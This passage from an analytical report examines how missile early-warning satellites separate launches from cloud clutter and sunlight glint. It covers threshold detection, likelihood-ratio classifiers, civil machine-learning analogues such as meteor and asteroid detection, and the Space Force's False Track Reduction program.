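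Pfeiffer, Tsai and colleagues, in *Background adaptive target detection and tracking with multiple observation and processing stages*, patented a more elaborate chain for a satellite with two sensors, one that scans a wide area and one that stares at chosen spots. It works as follows:

1. The software keeps a running average of each detector's readings and subtracts it, leaving only sudden changes. It also rejects spikes that are too sharp to be a real object.
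2. It estimates how much the remaining readings vary nearby, multiplies that by a set number, and reports a detection when a reading exceeds the result.
3. It predicts where a fixed point on the Earth would appear in the next scan. A detection that turns up there is probably clutter, although the software watches for changes in brightness in case it is a slow rocket under thrust. A series of detections that moves as a missile could becomes a possible track.
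4. It compares the track with stored altitudes and accelerations for known types of object, and discards the track if none fits.
5. It points the staring sensor at whatever is left and combines the result with tracks from other satellites.

The software also raises the multiplier in the second step if too many detections turn out to be noise, and it sets separate levels for parts of the view with different Sun angles. Pfeiffer and colleagues, who invented the chain, state that it cuts the false reports sent to the ground more than tenfold compared with earlier methods.

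Engineers call the second step constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. If the readings around a pixel average 100 units and typically vary by 10, software with a multiplier of five reports anything above 150. Over a broken cloud where readings average 300 and vary by 40, the threshold rises to 500. A plume that adds 100 units would trigger a detection in the first place but not in the second. Keeping the false alarm rate constant therefore lowers the probability of detection where the background varies more.

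*Gaussian* noise follows a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. *Quantum-enhanced algorithms for classical target detection in complex environments* (2020) gives the standard result that, against Gaussian noise, a threshold on a suitably filtered signal achieves the highest detection probability possible for a given false alarm rate. A learned classifier using the same data could at best match that performance, so it could improve on the threshold only where the background is not Gaussian.

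Another advantage of hand-written rules is that people can read them. If the software mistook a cloud for a launch, an engineer can follow the signal through each step and find the threshold that let it through. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that investigators traced the 1983 alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the Sun. But with a chain as long as the one in the patent, reading each rule is easier than predicting how the rules will behave together, especially once the thresholds start adjusting themselves.

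Better rules can also improve detection with old sensors. *Defense Support Program Satellites* (2010), an Air Force Space Command fact sheet, says that improvements to ground processing in 1995 enabled DSP to detect smaller missiles.

### How often noise crosses the line

A simple model shows what a brightness threshold can do by itself. A sensor with a million pixels, each read every ten seconds, would take 8.64 billion readings a day. Suppose first that the background contains only Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) called sigma.

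A Gaussian reading exceeds its average by more than five sigma about once in 3.5 million readings. With 8.64 billion readings a day, that is about 2,500 false crossings a day. At six sigma the odds fall to about one in a billion, or nine false crossings a day. Raising the threshold slightly removes almost all false crossings, which is why thresholds look so good in theory. A DSP satellite covers nearly half the planet in squares roughly a kilometre across, so each scan must include more than 100 million squares, and the daily counts would be over a hundred times higher than these.

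Real backgrounds contain far more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Lawrie and Lomheim note that cloud edges and coastlines break the Gaussian assumption, and that cloud clutter is "usually far from random". *Infrared small target detection based on isotropic constraint under complex background* (2020) tested detection software on sky scenes, where cloud edges were also the main source of false alarms, and on ground scenes, where exposed rocks, roads and buildings caused them.

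To add cloud edges to the model, suppose that one reading in 10,000, or 864,000 a day, comes from a cloud edge, and that these readings have five times the standard deviation of the rest. A threshold of five sigma for ordinary noise is only one standard deviation for the cloud edges, so about 16 per cent of their readings exceed it. They produce 137,000 false crossings a day, compared with 2,500 from noise. Raising the threshold to six sigma leaves 99,000, and getting down to nine a day would require about 21 sigma.

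The engineer might not anticipate the extra false crossings, because cloud edges are so rare that they raise the standard deviation (sigma) of all the readings by only about 0.1 per cent. Someone who measured sigma and assumed a bell curve would still expect nine false crossings a day at a six-sigma threshold, but would get about 11,000 times as many.

### The ROC curve

Suppose a launch in this model produces a faint plume that raises a pixel's reading by six sigma on average, against a quiet part of the background. Noise pushes individual readings above or below that average, so the chance of detecting the plume in a single reading depends on the threshold level.

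| Level | Detection probability per reading | False crossings a day, noise only | False crossings a day, with cloud edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 98% | 274,000 | 457,000 |
| 5 sigma | 84% | 2,500 | 140,000 |
| 6 sigma | 50% | 9 | 99,000 |
| 7 sigma | 16% | 0.01 | 70,000 |

Each row is one point on an ROC curve. With noise alone, the curve is steep, and allowing 2,500 false crossings a day instead of nine raises the detection probability from 50 to 84 per cent. Cloud edges shift the curve far toward more false crossings, so the same 84 per cent detection probability comes with 140,000 a day. A threshold of 21 sigma would control the false crossings from cloud edges, but the system would then miss practically every plume this faint.

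The older methods improve the trade-off between missed launches and false alarms by checking several scans. Lawrie and Lomheim required three detections in four scans. With the threshold at four sigma, this rule detects the faint plume 99.7 per cent of the time, while noise alone would produce three crossings in the same pixel only about once in three years. A missile moves, so the software must also search nearby pixels. If it accepts a match anywhere among 100 of them in each later scan, noise produces about eight false tracks a day, still far fewer than the 274,000 single crossings.

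However, confirmation takes time. Lawrie and Lomheim's sensor scanned every two seconds and could confirm a detection in four to six seconds. At DSP's rate of one scan every ten seconds, the same rule would take 20 to 30 seconds.

Repeated looks also work much less well against clouds. Noise differs from one scan to the next, but a bright cloud edge will probably still be bright ten seconds later, so repeated looks produce the same false detection. The chain therefore tests for movement. A cloud in a wind of 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in ten seconds and usually stays within its one-kilometre square, whereas an ICBM late in its powered flight covers tens of kilometres in that time.

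Some clutter appears to move because the place where the Sun reflects toward the satellite shifts across the clouds as the Earth turns. Forden suggests that a storm front crossing the edge of the Earth's disc could bring one thunderhead after another into the light. Faster scanning would help because a natural source is less likely to match a missile's path at many points than at a few. Forden guesses that SBIRS takes an image at least once a second, but warns against relying on this too much.

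Matching a signal to a stored missile profile is also difficult, because a plume's brightness rises and falls as the rocket climbs. In Forden's account, the plume is brightest at about 20 kilometres, fades to very low levels between roughly 40 and 90 kilometres, where there is little oxygen left to burn the unused fuel, and then brightens again. A threshold high enough to reject clouds may therefore lose the rocket in the middle of its ascent. But few natural sources would dim and recover in this way, so a rule or classifier that follows brightness over time could use this pattern to help recognise a launch.

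### When the clutter changes

CFAR detection is designed to handle changing backgrounds, but it usually assumes that only the average and the spread change, not the shape of the distribution. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) tested this assumption on simulated radar signals. The researchers set each detector's alarm level on one set of clutter, then tested the detector on clutter with more or fewer extreme spikes. The false alarm rates of two CFAR detectors drifted from the intended level, while a neural network's drifted much less. This is the most direct support in this report for the advocates' view of thresholds, although it concerns radar, and simulated clutter is more regular than real clutter.

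According to *Wilcoxon Nonparametric CFAR Scheme for Ship Detection in SAR Image* (2024), a CFAR detector's designed and actual false alarm rates "may be vastly different" when the background departs from the assumed distribution. The paper addresses this without machine learning, using a hand-written rule that relies on the ranks of readings instead of their sizes and can keep the false alarm rate constant as the distribution changes. A fair test of a learned classifier would compare it with a rule like this one.

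Better hardware can also reduce false alarms. Lawrie and Lomheim simulated sensors viewing a difficult scene with clouds between 4 and 10 kilometres high. With pixels covering 3.6 kilometres of ground, one reading in ten crossed a particular level. When they halved the width to 1.8 kilometres, one in 10,000 crossed the same level. This improvement didn't involve a classifier; smaller pixels mix less cloud with each point of heat. But they require more detectors and a larger telescope, and the sensor that performed best was also the heaviest and most expensive.

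These results are very uncertain, since the model of sunlight on clouds could be wrong about the clouds' brightness by a factor of up to three. Jeffrey and colleagues complained that designers had so little data on real backgrounds that they relied largely on conjecture. The same lack of data would make it hard to train a classifier.

### Two satellites looking at the same place

A second satellite removes much of the clutter that repeated looks cannot, most clearly glint. When a cloud reflects the Sun into one satellite, the reflection stays within a degree or two of the mirror angle, so a satellite in a very different direction will not receive it. Várnai and colleagues relied on this when they used other satellites to check what their camera had recorded.

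Ordinary sunlight on a high cloud, however, scatters in many directions, so both satellites may detect it. Each satellite measures only the direction of the source, but software can combine the two directions to locate the source and calculate its altitude. A source that stays at 10 kilometres is probably a cloud, but one that rises through 100 kilometres is not. Northrop Grumman's *Joint Tactical Ground Station (JTAGS)* reports that the company introduced this stereo processing in 1994 and that it is still used throughout the missile warning community.

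The Soviet Union also planned for overlapping views. Each Oko satellite could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so four were enough for continuous coverage, but the design called for up to nine. Podvig attributes this mainly to the lower risk that the Sun or reflections off clouds would blind several satellites at once. By 1982 seven were in orbit and their views overlapped for most of the day. The overlap did not prevent the false alarm in 1983, so having two views available does not guarantee that the system will use them well.

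The system loses some detections if both satellites must report, and Lawrie and Lomheim's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. Each sensor had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a missile in one scan and a 99 per cent chance of meeting the three-in-four rule. If two satellites succeed or fail independently, both will meet the rule about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. The figure will be lower if thick cloud hides the launch from both.

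### Why more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks

A sensor with less noise of its own would make fewer mistakes if engineers left the alarm threshold unchanged. But they usually want the extra sensitivity to detect fainter missiles, which means lowering the threshold, and a lower threshold also lets fainter clouds trigger alarms. The sensor for the newest American polar warning satellites, which Northrop Grumman received in 2026, will detect "faint heat signatures from ballistic and hypersonic threats", as ASDNews reported in *NGC Boosts Missile Warning with Next Gen Polar Infrared Sensor Delivery* (2026).

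In the model above, halving the sensor's noise and keeping the threshold at five sigma halves the brightness needed for a detection. Noise still causes 2,500 false crossings a day, but those from cloud edges nearly double, from 137,000 to about 267,000, because the edges are as bright as before and the threshold is lower. False tracks can increase even faster. If the software needs three crossings to form a track and the crossings are unrelated, doubling their number produces eight times as many accidental combinations. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company behind the false-track software, made the same point in a 2024 C4ISRNET article: "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get."

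More sensitive satellites also detect more real heat sources that aren't missiles. DSP grew from 2,000 detectors to 6,000 over its lifetime, and Richelson reports that it detected bombers using their afterburners, aircraft crashes and ammunition explosions. In October and November 1975, one satellite recorded intense infrared signals on five occasions, once for more than four hours. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was testing a laser to blind it, but later concluded that the source was most likely burning pipelines. A brightness threshold correctly detects such sources, but distinguishing them from missiles requires information about how they move and how long they last.

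*Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the US Space Force's procurement command, gives the only recent public figures for the scale of the problem: more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These numbers imply only five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes's figure for Buckley was six to twenty missiles in a single quiet shift. The ratio may refer to an earlier stage, before the software discards most of the tracks, and the 6,500 may be what people see. If so, the existing rules already remove the great majority of false tracks, and a classifier would have to sort the difficult remainder. If the ratio applies to the 6,500, crews are looking at almost nothing but false tracks, and even a modest classifier could save them a great deal of work.

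## Training a classifier to reject clutter, weather and sunlight

The technical case for a learned classifier starts from a theorem in statistics that identifies the best possible way to separate two kinds of signal, given everything a sensor has measured. A classifier trained on examples can approximate that rule without anyone writing it down, but how closely depends on the examples. The US Space Force has reported one test of such a classifier on real missile tracks, and civil scientists have published fuller results on meteors, asteroids and gas plumes.

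### Combining the evidence in one number

A detector must decide whether a set of measurements came from a launch or from clutter. The likelihood ratio compares the two explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of these measurements from a launch ÷ probability of these measurements from clutter

If a combination of brightness, colour and movement is 500 times as common among launches as among clutter, its likelihood ratio is 500. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, restated in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), shows that if a detector reports a launch whenever this ratio exceeds a chosen level, no other rule using the same measurements can detect more launches at the same false alarm rate per harmless event.

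Each combination of measurements that the classifier accepts as a missile raises both the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. To detect the most missiles within a fixed limit on false alarms, the classifier should accept the combinations with the highest likelihood ratios first and work down the list until it reaches the limit.

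An invented example shows the size of the possible gain. Suppose a satellite measures brightness and movement, both with independent Gaussian noise, and a launch raises each by an average of three standard deviations. To detect 88 per cent of launches with a threshold on brightness alone, engineers would have to accept 324 false alarms for every 10,000 clutter signals. At the same detection rate, requiring signals to pass separate thresholds for brightness and movement would reduce that to 48, and using the likelihood ratio would reduce it to 10. Here, using the likelihood ratio means setting a threshold on the sum of the two measurements, so a very bright source can pass with slightly less movement.

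Most of the improvement in this example comes from measuring movement, which existing warning software already does. Only the drop from 48 to 10 comes from weighing the two measurements together. Weighing measurements together can help more when there are dozens of them, because if each has its own rule, a real launch has dozens of chances to fail one.

Engineers can't calculate the likelihood ratio directly, because nobody has a formula for all the ways a cloud can look to an infrared satellite, so they train a classifier to estimate it from examples. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of launches and clutter signals, and 90 per cent of the signals with certain measurements were launches. The ideal score for such a signal is 0.9, and dividing 0.9 by 0.1 gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If the training data contain 1,000 clutter signals for every launch, the same calculation gives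 ratios that are 1,000 times too small, but the signals stay in the same order and the engineers can choose a different cut-off. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that a classifier's score can replace the likelihood ratio without any loss if it ranks signals in the same order as the ratio does.

The theorem applies only when the data can come from just two sources and the probabilities for both are completely specified (*Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification*, 2024). A new type of missile or an unfamiliar kind of weather breaks that condition. Real classifiers also learn from a limited number of examples. In *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023) compared several neural network designs on Gaussian data and simulated particle collisions, and found that some approximated the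 likelihood ratio better than others. The estimates are likely to be least reliable for clutter that closely resembles a launch, because an archive will contain few examples of it.

Hand-written rules also do poorly in new conditions. Hruby and Miller write that machine learning typically covers many more conditions if there is enough training data.

### Building a classifier

The civil project that most resembles missile warning is a NASA program for finding bolides, or bright meteors, in data from two American weather satellites, GOES-16 and GOES-17. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Each satellite carries a lightning camera that watches almost a whole hemisphere at 500 frames a second. An onboard threshold discards everything except sudden brightening, as on a missile warning satellite. Meteors are rare, hot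 and fast, and the clutter is mainly lightning and glint.

**Labelling.** The team began with hand-written filters, which produced 100 to 200 candidate meteors a day. Reviewers then looked for a straight path and for brightness that rose gradually and fell quickly, and checked cloud images for nearby storms. When both satellites had recorded an event, they could also work out its altitude, which helped them tell meteors from lightning, since lightning occurs at about 10 kilometres and meteors usually glow well above 30. After more than a year they had about 650 confirmed meteors for each satellite. For clutter, the team used a random 2 per cent of all signals, more than a million for GOES-16 alone. They didn't check these individually and accepted that a few would be meteors.

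The classifier learns any mistakes the reviewers make. Smith and colleagues found too many confirmed meteors in the region that both satellites watch, and suspect that reviewers trusted an event more when they saw it twice. The labels in a missile warning archive presumably depend on the crews' verdicts and later intelligence. A small launch that everyone overlooked would be labeled a false track, and the classifier would learn to reject similar launches.

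**Choosing features.** A feature is a number that describes a signal. The meteor classifier uses nine: the number of light pulses, their duration, two measures of how straight the path is, three measures of the shape and smoothness of the brightness curve, the total energy, and the distance from the point where the Earth's surface would reflect the Sun into the camera. A missile classifier could use similar features:

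- **Brightness over time**, including the fading and recovery of a plume as the rocket climbs.
- **Spectral ratio**, the brightness in one infrared band divided by that in another, which differs between hot exhaust gas and reflected sunlight.
- **Motion**, including speed, acceleration and altitude.
- **Angle to the Sun**, which shows how likely glint is at that place and time.

Sodders names only motion, speed and altitude among the "dozens of features" in the Space Force's program. Colour has helped in related work on detecting plumes in satellite images. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) adds a near-infrared band because plumes and clouds look very similar in visible light.

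The angle to the Sun affects how strongly brightness indicates a launch, although it gives no information about the source itself. Glint is common near the mirror angle, so a bright spot there is weak evidence of a launch. A classifier would therefore need more evidence of other kinds there, and would also take longer to identify a real launch. In the meteor classifier, the distance to the reflection point accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of total feature importance, a rough measure of how much each feature helps to separate the examples. One measure of the shape of the brightness curve accounted for almost a third.

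Smith and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, fitted to a random part of the data. The team set aside a third of the examples for testing. Simpler classifiers performed worse.

**Choosing the cut-off.** The team chose a cut-off score of 0.6, which gave about five detections a day, few enough for people to check, and found more than 70 per cent of the known meteors. With a cut-off high enough to make 95 per cent of its detections correct, the program would have missed nearly all of the meteors. Designers of a missile warning system would instead have to decide first how many missed launches they could accept, then set the cut-off accordingly.

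The events lost to a stricter cut-off are mostly faint ones. In *Second-timescale Glints from Satellites and Space Debris Detected with Tomo-e Gozen*, Tanaka, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find brief flashes of sunlight from objects in orbit, using artificial flashes added to real images. At their chosen cut-off, it found about 90 per cent of the brighter test flashes but about half of those near the camera's detection limit. After the team removed streaks with a hand-written rule, because the network had no category for them, people confirmed 1,554 of the remaining 1,759 candidates, or 88 per cent.

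A test with too little clutter can overstate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a program detects 90 meteors in a test and makes 10 false detections, so that 90 per cent of its reports are correct. If the test contained one-fiftieth of the normal clutter, the same program would make 500 false detections for every 90 meteors in normal use, and only 15 per cent of its reports would be correct. Smith and colleagues had to correct for this factor of fifty. Testers should also use data recorded after the training period. If they divide the archive at random, signals from the same storm can end up in both the training and the test data, and the test will overstate how well the program handles new storms.

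### Results on meteors, asteroids and gas plumes

The meteor classifier greatly outperformed the hand-written filters:

| | GOES-16, filters | GOES-16, classifier | GOES-17, filters | GOES-17, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 28,385 | 1,715 | 36,397 | 1,880 |
| Known meteors found | 466 | 788 | 466 | 775 |
| Other detections per known meteor | 60 | 1.2 | 77 | 1.4 |
| Share of known meteors found | 67.2% | 74.0% | 68.5% | 72.4% |

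The filters ran for about 14 months and the classifier covered 17, during which the list of known meteors also grew. The classifier produced about 97 per cent fewer false detections a day than the filters. The true improvement could be slightly larger, because some of the classifier's unconfirmed detections may have been real meteors that nobody had checked.

But the comparison favours the classifier in other ways. The scoring period overlaps the period that supplied the training examples. Most of the known meteors were found by the filters or the classifier, so a meteor that both missed usually doesn't count against either. The filters were also a prototype and lacked three of the classifier's nine features. Those three account for only about a quarter of the total feature importance, so they probably don't explain most of the improvement, but better filters would have narrowed the gap.

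Glint remained a problem. The GOES-16 detections that reviewers rejected were concentrated in bands near the equator and around solar power plants in Nevada and California. The rejected GOES-17 detections were concentrated at two points in the Pacific because of a cluster of faulty pixels, which Smith and colleagues expected to be easy to remove. The program has since improved. A 2024 abstract for the Astronomical Data Analysis Software & Systems conference describes a neural network that checks the detections that the random forest accepts, and SciTechDaily quotes Smith as saying that four out of five detections are now real.

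An asteroid survey provides a cleaner test, and its errors are more like the false tracks in missile warning. The ATLAS telescopes in Hawaii photograph each patch of sky four times in half an hour, and software links detections that lie along a line into a possible asteroid path. Stars, noise and electronic faults create many hundreds of false paths. Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau (2021), in *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey*, trained one neural network to classify each image and another to judge the four classifications together. They trained the second network on one lunar month of observations and tested it on the next. Each month included about 27,600 paths that matched no known object, and 98 per cent of these were false.

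The program wrongly rejected 0.4 per cent of real asteroids and cut the number of candidates that astronomers had to screen by 90 per cent. If that reduction applied to the test month, real asteroids would have risen from about 2 to about 20 per cent of the candidates. The same loss rate would be harder to accept in missile warning. Sodders's figures imply five or six real events a month, so the software would reject a real one about every four years.

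Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau did not train the image network to recognise the effects of clouds or stray reflections inside the telescope. Examples were difficult to assemble because these effects were rare and varied widely in appearance. Clouds and reflections are the main sources of clutter for warning satellites, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to those satellites. However, the Space Force has a much larger archive of such clutter than an asteroid survey would.

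Classifiers improve much less on rules that people have already refined. *Deep Learning for Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2024) compares a random forest with hand-written rules for recognising gamma-ray bursts, which are distant explosions, in satellite data, where solar flares and particles near the satellite can cause false detections. The rule for these bursts performed only about 6 per cent worse than the forest. A high score from the forest could also be wrong, as when it gave one real burst an 84.7 per cent probability of being a false detection.

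*Automated Supervised Identification of Thunderstorm Ground Enhancements (TGEs)* (2025) describes a classifier that detects bursts of particles from thunderclouds. Trained on data from 2024, it was 98.5 per cent accurate on events from 2018 to 2023. But its thresholds for recognising a burst agreed with the criteria that staff had used for fifteen years. Its main advantage was a continuous score, which lets users adjust its sensitivity more finely than fixed limits do.

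Recent work on methane leaks supports the advocates' case against simple thresholds, but also shows that hand-written physics is still useful. According to *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025), certain surface materials and processing errors can produce false signals as strong as real plumes, so no threshold on strength can separate them. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system where a neural network flags possible plumes and a physical model of how the gas absorbs light then scores them. This combination far outperformed machine learning alone and found 157 methane releases that earlier searches of two years of data had missed. A missile warning system could work the same way, with a classifier flagging possible launches and a model of rocket flight checking them.

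There is less public evidence on military radars. According to a 2020 award abstract reproduced by Inknowvation, the contractor TSC had developed machine-learning programs to reject harmless objects in missile defence radar data. TSC had demonstrated feasibility only on a substitute problem and planned to test the programs on real measurements later.

### False Track Reduction

Northrop Grumman developed the Space Force's program, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the SBIRS satellites. A Space Force team led by Anita McCorvey had won $3 million for the idea in an internal competition in 2022, and the total budget was $5.4 million. Sodders reports that the program assesses tracks in real time and works alongside the existing processing software. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any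 real event.

Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gives 80 per cent and specifies that the figure applies to the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* web page gives 70 per cent. The company does not explain the difference, which could come from a different version of the program or a more cautious cut-off.

With 1,200 false alarms for every real event, an 80 per cent reduction would leave 240. If the program rejected no real launches, their share of all tracks would rise from about 0.08 per cent to about 0.41 per cent. A 70 per cent reduction would leave 360 false alarms and raise the share to about 0.28 per cent. Either result would be a large improvement, but more than 99 per cent of the tracks would still be false. To reach one false track per real launch, roughly what the meteor classifier achieved,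 the program would have to remove 99.9 per cent of the false alarms.

An 80 per cent reduction is believable, since it is smaller than the reductions for meteors and asteroids. The existing missile warning rules have had decades of work, so they probably leave less room for improvement than the prototype meteor filters did.

The claim that the program discarded no real events is harder to judge, because neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman has published how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If real tracks were as rare in the study as in normal operation, there were only about 83. A program that discards 3.5 per cent of real tracks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of keeping all 83. If half the tracks were real, the same result would be far stronger evidence that the program rarely discards real events.

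Northrop Grumman also hasn't published the ROC curve, the cut-off or the results for different types of missile and clutter, and it hasn't said whether the test tracks came from a later period than the training tracks. It hasn't compared the program with an improved set of hand-written rules either. The company may have shared all of this with the Space Force, which has good reasons to keep an enemy from learning which launches its software handles worst.

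It is also unclear what the program does with a rejected track. Sodders writes that it will reduce the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET that it would mark a track as unlikely to be a missile and still show it to the operator for a decision. Marking tracks is safer than hiding them, because an operator can still catch a real launch that the program has misjudged. It also saves less work, since someone must look at every track.

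### Whether the program entered service

In 2023, the Space Force expected to accept the program for operations by the end of March 2025, and Reim reported that operational use would start that year. No public announcement confirms that this happened in 2025 or 2026.

The Space Force did accept other missile warning software that uses machine learning. According to Space Operations Command, the squadron at Buckley began using new data processing from a program called FORGE on 23 September 2025. FORGE handles data from SBIRS and will do so for its successors. The announcement doesn't mention False Track Reduction. Northrop Grumman may have added it to the older ground system before the change, the Space Force may have incorporated it into FORGE, or the project may have ended.

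SciTec, which developed the FORGE processing software, says it uses machine learning throughout and is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system" (SciTec, 2025). It emphasises detecting more and stealthier threats sooner and tracking them for longer, but gives no figures for false alarms. Its description suggests that commanders have used at least part of the improvement to detect more missiles, so machine learning could improve American warning without reducing false tracks.

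Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for programs to interpret data on missile and space threats. The unit said companies should show that their programs are significantly faster and more accurate than existing systems. If the Pentagon published such a comparison, even in outline, outsiders could judge the advocates' claim much better than they can from Northrop Grumman's figures.

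Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired its last two DSP satellites and is preparing to field a new generation. A program trained on SBIRS archives would probably need retraining to work as well on new sensors, and Stengel says engineers will also have to add new foreign missiles to its training data.

### What crews gain from fewer false tracks

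A classifier that removes 80 per cent of false tracks may mostly remove those that crews already dismiss quickly. If its designers set the cut-off so that it rejects no real launches, it will reject only tracks that look very unlike a launch, and an experienced operator would probably recognise many of these immediately. The remaining 20 per cent would then include most of the difficult cases. But a program can weigh dozens of measurements at once, so it may correctly reject some tracks that people find hard to judge. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman has published how long crews spent on the rejected tracks, so there is no way to tell whether most of them were easy or hard for crews to dismiss.

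The program's value depends heavily on how long crews spend on the tracks it would remove. If crews see all 6,500 potential events a month, they handle about 217 a day. Suppose the 173 that the program would remove each take ten seconds and the other 43 or so each take two minutes. The crew would spend almost two hours a day on tracks, and removing 80 per cent of the false ones would save only a quarter of that time. If every track took equally long, the program would save 80 per cent of the time.

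Saving this time would mainly make a real launch less likely to appear while the operator is busy with a false track. With a single operator and tracks arriving at random, a launch would find the operator busy about 8 per cent of the time without the program. The program would cut this to 6 per cent if the rejected tracks were easy, and to 1.6 per cent if all tracks took equally long. The real figures are probably lower, since a command centre has several operators. But clutter doesn't arrive evenly, and the program would be most useful when the Sun lights up a line of storms or a war produces many real launches, because the crew could then fall behind.

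It would also help crews cope with the increase in tracks, both real and false, that McCorvey's team expected from additional satellites and world events. If the number of false tracks rose fivefold, an 80 per cent reduction would bring it back to today's level. Without the program, the Space Force would have to hire more people, raise its thresholds and miss some faint missiles, or give crews less time for each track.

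Civil projects show that a classifier can usefully reduce the number of detections people have to check. Smith and colleagues found it laborious to check more than 100 possible meteors a day, and their classifier cut that number to a handful. But they could leave the checking until the next morning, while missile warning crews must send their first report within a minute or so.

To show that the program keeps false alarms from leaving the warning station, its developers would need to test it on the false tracks that crews did not dismiss, including every report a crew released and later found to be wrong. If it rejected none of those, commanders would receive as many false reports as before, unless crews used the time it saved them to catch more errors themselves.

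## Telling a benign launch from an attack

Even if a classifier rejected every cloud and glint, crews would still have to assess real rockets, nearly all of them harmless. The United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to Wright and Fetter's *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026). Missile tests, research rockets and short-range missiles in regional wars add to that number. Machine learning can help crews work out what kind of rocket is flying and where it could land, but it is much less useful for working out why someone launched it.

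### What the sensors measure

American analysts recognise most satellite launches quickly. Wright and Fetter list the evidence: the rocket leaves a known space centre, the booster is a known satellite launcher, it climbs the way such launchers do, and a published notice has warned pilots to expect it.

Infrared satellites supply most of this evidence. Two satellites together can locate the launch site and measure the rocket's height and direction. Changes in the plume's brightness show when one stage burns out and the next ignites, and those times differ between types of rocket. The satellites also show how many rockets are flying, which matters because most plans for a nuclear attack would involve many.

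The impact point is harder to predict because it depends on the rocket's speed when its engine stops. In Wright and Fetter's calculations, a warhead needs about 6.3 kilometres per second to travel 7,500 kilometres by the most efficient path, and 6.9 to travel 10,000. Between those distances, each extra metre per second adds about 4 kilometres of range. If the last stage gains 30 metres per second every second, the predicted impact point moves about 125 kilometres for each second the engine runs.

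A satellite launcher passes through the same speeds as an ICBM while accelerating to the 7.8 kilometres per second it needs for a low orbit. Its predicted impact point may briefly cross a foreign country before it moves rapidly around the Earth and disappears as the launcher reaches orbit. A satellite launcher also tends to burn for longer than an ICBM and to fly a flatter path in its later stages.

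Commanders cannot always wait for these differences to appear. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams must report their confidence in the fourth minute, when many ICBMs are still burning their engines. That first report therefore depends mainly on the launch site, the direction and how closely the rocket resembles those in earlier launches. A classifier could help most with comparing the rocket to earlier ones.

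### Identifying the rocket

Engineers call identifying a missile's type "typing". STRATCOM's manual, in a passage Hayes reproduces, treats a typing mistake as a reporting error even when the launch was real, because the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". The US Space Force is still working on the problem. Reim's *LM To Prototype New Algorithms For OPIR Missile Tracking Satellites* reports that the service's procurement command gave Lockheed Martin a $5.2 million contract to develop prototype typing software for infrared satellites.

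Ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and some satellite launchers can move similarly while their engines are burning, which makes them hard to tell apart, particularly when the measurements are few or noisy (López García, 2026, *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*).

The most informative public test, in Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, used altitudes and speeds from three rocket manufacturers' webcasts of real launches. Of the 122 launches, 80 were to low orbits, 33 were to higher orbits or beyond, and nine were suborbital.

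The program compares up to 30 seconds of an unknown flight with the records of all the other launches. Two rockets of the same type may fire their engines at slightly different times or rates, so the program stretches or compresses the records in time where this improves the match. It then classifies the flight by a vote among the three closest launches, giving less weight to common kinds of launch.

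This program misidentified the rocket's manufacturer in 12.2 per cent of trials and the kind of destination in 12.0 per cent. Most of the destination errors confused low orbits with higher ones. The program recognised 98 per cent of the suborbital samples from a single observation, and all of them after 20 seconds. It mistook no more than 1 per cent of orbital launches for suborbital ones at first, and no more than 0.3 per cent after 30 seconds. China and Russia launched 110 space rockets in 2025. At that rate, a 0.3 per cent error rate would mean mistaking an orbital launch for a suborbital one about once every three years.

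That is a good result, but none of the nine suborbital flights was a missile attack, and nine is a small sample. A program that misjudged a quarter of all suborbital flights would still have about a one-in-thirteen chance of getting all nine right. The webcasts also gave the program clean figures for altitude and speed, which a warning system has to estimate from a moving point of light.

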